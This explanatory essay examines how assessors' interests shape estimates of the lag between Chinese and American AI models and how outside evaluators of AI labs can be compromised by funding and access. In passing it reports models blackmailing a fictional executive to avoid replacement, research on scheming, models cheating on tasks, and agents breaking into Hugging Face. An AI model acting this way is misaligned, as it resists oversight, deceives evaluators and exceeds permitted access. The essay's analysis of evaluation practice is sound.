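CAISI gave equal weight to five fields. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one current test each and software had two, so the three tests on which DeepSeek's V4 Pro did badly carried about half the weight. If all nine benchmarks had counted equally, those three would have carried a third, and the estimated gap would probably have been smaller. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so DeepSeek's poor scores could not have influenced the choice.

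DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, but it did not necessarily hide bad results. It could not have run PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. This kind of optimism also doesn't seem limited to China. SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how far their published scores exceeded independent ones, though its data had the weaknesses described earlier.

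### Several assessments of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which had come out 61 and 19 days earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI disputed Z.ai's claim about coding because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

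When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai. Without it, the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower. An assessor that wanted to make the model look weak could have left the prompt out and truthfully said that every model had received the same instructions.

GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's own set of 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, but UK AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. UK AISI had previously measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a senior UK AISI official put the gap at perhaps only 5 to 7 months in early June, shortly before GLM-5.2 came out.

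yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the overall index published by Artificial Analysis. On that index GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old.

### How much of the spread follows interest

These are the main estimates, grouped by what they compare. The last column gives the answer that would suit the assessor.

| What it compares | Date | Assessor | Lag in months | Answer that suits it |
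|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US, no measure given | April 2025 | Unnamed US executive | 3 | Unknown |
| China and US, overall | About the start of 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 (average since 2023) | None obvious |
| China and US, overall | May 2026 | DeepSeek's data, as CAISI reads them | 2 | Narrow gap |
| China and US, overall | May 2026 | CAISI | 8 | Wide gap |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, overall | June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 | None obvious |
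| GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | July 2026 | CAISI | 6 | Wide gap |
| Open and closed models, overall | October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 | None obvious |
| Open and closed models, overall | May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 | None obvious |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, coding | June 2026 | Z.ai | 0.6 to 2 | Narrow gap |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | July 2026 | CAISI | 4 | Wide gap |
| Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 | Narrow gap, if any |
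| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 | None obvious |

The Chinese developers, who gain most from a narrow gap, gave the two lowest estimates. DeepSeek's data imply a gap six months smaller than CAISI's estimate. Z.ai's estimate for coding is at least two months lower than the one implied by CAISI's PortBench result. These differences fit the developers' interests, but they used different tests, so the figures don't show whether they deliberately chose favourable tests or honestly disagreed about what to measure.

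There is little sign that organisational interests biased CAISI's estimates. It put V4 Pro eight months behind, one month more than Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. The extra month would suit the Commerce Department, but it is small compared with the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded. CAISI and UK AISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability on short tasks to the same American model, even though a wide gap suits CAISI more than UK AISI. The two institutes used different tasks, but they are not fully independent, because they work together and CAISI uses UK AISI's testing software.

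The same assessor's estimates can differ by more than this, depending on the choice of measure. Epoch AI has published average lags of three, four and seven months, depending partly on the dates and on whether it compared open models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar but not identical, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. SPAR found that the American lead in scores varied from 1.4% to 6.8% across three measures.

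The same score can give two estimates of the lag, depending on which American model is used for comparison. Epoch AI gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, which it slightly outscored, or five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher.

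Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show the same difficulty. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the model's benchmark scores, taken at face value, put it level with American models released in the previous few weeks, but argues against that reading. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, in April. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which put it three months behind by that measure. But on average it reached only step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6 had, which implies a lag of five months. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

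### Errors that all the assessors may share

Public benchmarks may make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, as Meta did for Chatbot Arena. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, every assessor that relies mainly on public benchmarks will underestimate the lag. V4 Pro's results are consistent with such tuning, since it kept up with Opus 4.6 on familiar tests but fell behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions were not public. But the gap may have appeared on those two tests because they are harder. Both models scored at least 90% on the science test GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

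Two other features of the tests could make the gap look too wide. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not adapt its methods to them. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches American ones through cloud services, so an American developer that hosts its own model could in principle see the private test questions.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to how long a Chinese developer will need to match the best current American models. UK AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July, Kimi K3 was tested on 41 browser flaws and could not build an exploit for any of them that let an attacker run code of their choice. The strongest American models built one for 20 of the flaws on average.

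Finally, assessors mostly compare released models, and developers on both sides may have better ones in private. Suppose American companies hold their models back for four months before release and Chinese companies for one. A lag of eight months between public releases would then mean a lag of 11 months between what the laboratories actually have:

$$8 + 4 - 1 = 11$$

If Chinese companies held models back for longer than American ones, the true lag would be shorter than the published estimate. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for about nine weeks, but outsiders do not know how long companies in either country usually hold models back.

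## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but an outside evaluator that wants to test it earlier needs the developer's permission. The developer also decides how long the evaluator has for testing, and usually has some say over what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that hopes to be invited again therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money from the developer. It may also have a reason to be harsh, because alarming results attract attention and donations.

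### Access, time and money

Most specialist evaluators are small non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands.

Evaluators have different rules about payment. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no compensation for assessing risk, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others.

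Outside evaluators are often shorter of time than of money. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release, reduced the scope of its work, and then got only four. AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. A rushed evaluator is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist, so a tight deadline tends to make a model look safer whatever the evaluator's motives.

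*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. They can study unreleased models, training methods and accidents, and question staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the evaluator and developer agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying. It also suggests security measures such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that the developer could undermine the assessment if it has too much control over the evaluator's notes.

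### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Within a week Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty employees would test Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying for this work even though the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

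Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this as a possible conflict. A harsh report could also put that consulting business at risk, which may be a bigger problem than the direct fee.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, have direct contact with company boards, and publish their findings after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material. Companies could pay for the work, but payment could not depend on the findings. The signatories also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, a condition that Accenture would probably not meet.

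OpenAI announced its own first embedded assessors in November, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. It had already fired three employees, two of whom said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, embedded evaluators at OpenAI will learn less from interviews, even if their formal access is good.

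In the White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page document is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor without breaking the law.

NPR reported around the time of the accord that no law yet required a developer to use an outside evaluator, though audits under an Illinois law will begin in 2028. In September California's governor signed one bill that sets up a framework for *independent verification organisations* and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also provide for independent verification organisations.

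The policy non-profit Fathom proposed the idea in 2025 as a marketplace of government-licensed evaluators, and helped draft the federal bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would exclude incompetent evaluators. But if developers could still choose among the licence holders, the most lenient would get the most work, so licensing would do less to prevent rubber-stamping.

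### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required the plants to have environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

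The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed several rules for them together.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers re-measured about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, auditors passed 88% of the offending plants. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they had chosen the readings to fit it.

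The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

Nobody can tell from this experiment how much each change contributed, because no group of plants got random assignment without the central fund, or the central fund without the re-checks. The accuracy bonus did start later, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of the new system. The re-checks alone could have been a strong deterrent. If an auditor falsified ten readings and engineers re-measured a fifth of all readings at random, the chance that they would re-measure at least one false reading was

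$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

AI developers could copy the payment rules more easily than the re-checks. An engineer can check an auditor's figure by measuring the smoke from a chimney again a few weeks later, but no such measurement can check an evaluator's judgement that a model could not help a novice make a weapon. Gujarat also had a market of roughly interchangeable auditors, whereas Freedman estimates that the whole field of AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations. The experiment is still strong evidence that auditors whom a company chooses and pays can report badly wrong results, and that the same people can do much better under other rules.

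### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, is the closest thing evaluators have to common rules on independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the latest update of version 1 to December 2025. Evaluators largely wrote the rules themselves. SecureBio helped develop them, and METR reports in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its staff contributed. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 fill in a checklist for each assessment.

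Section 2.2 of the standard requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This does not forbid payment. In describing how it meets the standard, SecureBio says it discloses any funding and never accepts funding that depends on its results.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any shares a competitor owns in the evaluator (third item).

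*Employment.* The fifth item asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard for independent evaluation as requiring at least open-ended access to the model, enough computing power and time, and evaluators' control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. It does not let them remove results for being unfavourable, and it states whether any removals materially affect its conclusions.

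### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in two blog posts in late 2026. The second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1 for loopholes.

He is right that the question on employment covers only people who hold both jobs at once. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has a pending offer from OpenAI, could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

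The general duty in section 2.4 partly closes this gap, since a pending job offer is a potential conflict of interest. When METR reviewed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment and mentioned the talks in its published disclosures. But a general duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant. Bak-Coleman found that METR's checklist for an earlier report on OpenAI did not mention that a contributor had recently worked there.

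He also objects that section 2.2 bars control only by the developer under review, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. His example is Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an assessor of OpenAI in 2026. He concedes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the investment had any influence, it would give Goodfire a reason to be too hard on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator will be too lenient.

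His point about future access is the most serious, because no disclosure can fix it. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more reviews for a developer, and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing them all by 10 percentage points. It would then expect to lose one review, on average, by writing the harsh report, even though nobody has threatened it and no fee depends on the result. An unpaid evaluator has the same problem if it values the access. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on this pressure, in which researchers who depend on a company's computing resources avoid findings that might end the arrangement.

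Bak-Coleman's last main criticism concerns donors. His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He argues that AEF-1 lets a donor hold an undisclosed stake in the company under review. The checklist does seem to lack a question about this, though an evaluator that knew of such a stake could hardly call it irrelevant under section 2.4.

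A donor could bias the results in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if evaluators reassure investors about the company. A donor who gives money because he fears AI may prefer frightening results, and one person can have both motives. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed any finding. He says he is concerned with public trust as well as actual influence, and he applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

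The forum's supporters replied to his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted his second post. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, offered a better defence when he told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. That is true, and banning all of them would leave evaluations to people who know less about the models. But letting former employees do the work doesn't justify leaving their former jobs off a form.

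### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can learn with unusually good access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed researchers and saw internal forecasts, data on training and computing power, and test scores for unreleased models.

They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. Employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews and is much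 weaker evidence than the test scores.

METR's estimate was close to Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave a speed-up of about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. The difference therefore seems to come from newer data, and the comparison gives little sign that Anthropic deflated its figure.

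They may disagree more about what the number means. In September, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below its danger threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently crossed its threshold of "dramatic" acceleration. An estimate of 1.9 cannot settle this, because it is just under two and its range extends well above two. The outcome depends on how Anthropic interprets "dramatic", since its policy leaves that judgement to the company.

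Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. According to uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

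Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but the company that benefits from secrecy also decides what must stay secret. METR's right to announce the gaps is a valuable safeguard because readers of its report, unlike the readers in Dye's disclosure model, at least know that the missing evidence exists.

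### Evaluators who gain from alarm

Evaluators can also have an interest in finding danger. A report that a model deceived its testers gets more attention than a report that it did nothing unusual, and a donor worried about AI may think the alarming result was a better use of their money.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made a version of this criticism from inside UK AISI in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s experiments that seemed to show that apes could learn human language. Critics later found that the ape researchers had read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues argued that studies of scheming also often relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and described models in terms of human motives. They noted that many of the papers came from a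 small, close-knit group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon, and warned of bias and groupthink.

That criticism is more credible because it ran against the institute's interest. UK AISI exists to study the dangers of AI and would seem more important if scheming were well established. Summerfield and colleagues did not claim that scheming was impossible, and they wanted research on it to continue, with better experiments.

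In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, accused the researchers of reworking their prompts until they got a result that would make headlines. The researchers had openly said that they built the scenario to leave the models few other options, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They defended the work as a search for failures that might matter later, when companies give models more freedom.

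Both sides have a point. Testers are supposed to look for failures, and one good example proves that a failure is possible, but it cannot show how common the failure is unless readers know how many scenarios the testers tried. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios, and researchers try 200. The chance that they find at least one example is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If evaluators publish only their most alarming example, readers may think the model is much more dangerous than it is. Meta benefited from the same kind of selection when it chose one model out of 27 for the Chatbot Arena, although it was looking for the most attractive result.

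Evaluators are getting more money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR announced the money before it published its report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the report cannot have prompted the commitments. Growing concern about AI could have increased both the donations and the number of alarming findings.

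METR does not seem to always prefer frightening answers. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest of three possible time horizons. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, told NPR that there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for long-term goals.

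An evaluator's wish to keep access and its wish to alarm may not offset each other, because it can satisfy both by finding that AI in general is dangerous but that the company that gave it access is behaving responsibly. A finding of rapid progress may also suit the developer. METR's report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and it could help with either. The finding may still be correct, but McCandlish's agreement adds little evidence for it.

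### Which remedy removes which bias

Each of the proposed reforms addresses a different source of bias.

| Remedy | What it would mostly remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Funding from a common pool | Fear of losing the developer's fees | Fear of losing access, and the developer's choice of evaluator |
| Random assignment | The developer's choice of a lenient evaluator | Weak access, and beliefs that most evaluators share |
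| Publication of all results | Selective disclosure by developers and evaluators | Tests that were too weak to find anything |
| Government testers with a legal right of access | Dependence on the developer for money and permission | The government's own interests |

Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long run, but funding reform alone would not be enough if developers still chose their evaluators. Suppose five honest evaluators estimate a model's danger, and their estimates differ at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest estimate will be, on average, 11.6 points below the mean. A developer that can guess which evaluator will be most lenient, perhaps from earlier reports, can get that lower estimate by choosing that evaluator, without influencing anybody.

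Assigning evaluators at random would bring the average reduction to zero. It would also weaken their incentive to protect future access, because a harsh report would no longer affect who gets the next job. But few organisations can test AI models for biological weapons risks or study a company's research from within, and a draw between two candidates is hardly random. The pool of candidates must also be chosen impartially. Team B's organisers in 1976 did not work for the agency under review, but they chose members who already agreed with them.

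The pool could have a similar problem if one donor supplied most of it. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. It also proposes that third parties run all the benchmarks developers report at launch, including developers' private tests. Developers could then no longer choose a more favourable harness for their own model than for a rival's.

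Publishing everything is the only remedy in the table that works against both lenient and alarmist evaluators. A developer could not hide a bad result, and an evaluator could not present one disturbing transcript without the hundreds of dull ones. Some details of biological and hacking tests would have to remain secret, but the number of tests and the range of scores seldom need to, and readers could learn a good deal from those alone. Even with full publication, readers would learn little about a model that evaluators had only four days to test.

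Government testers do not depend on a developer for fees, but they need its permission to test an unreleased model unless the law gives them a right to do so. Their roles can also be unequal. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute that does not run the models has to trust the results of those that do.

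A government also has industries to promote and rivals to worry about. CAISI, for example, belongs to a department that promotes American industry. The Pentagon's test director, who also reports to Congress, is better protected. A similar official for AI would need the right to enter any laboratory, a budget that did not depend on finding danger, and a term long enough to outlast a minister who disliked the official's findings.
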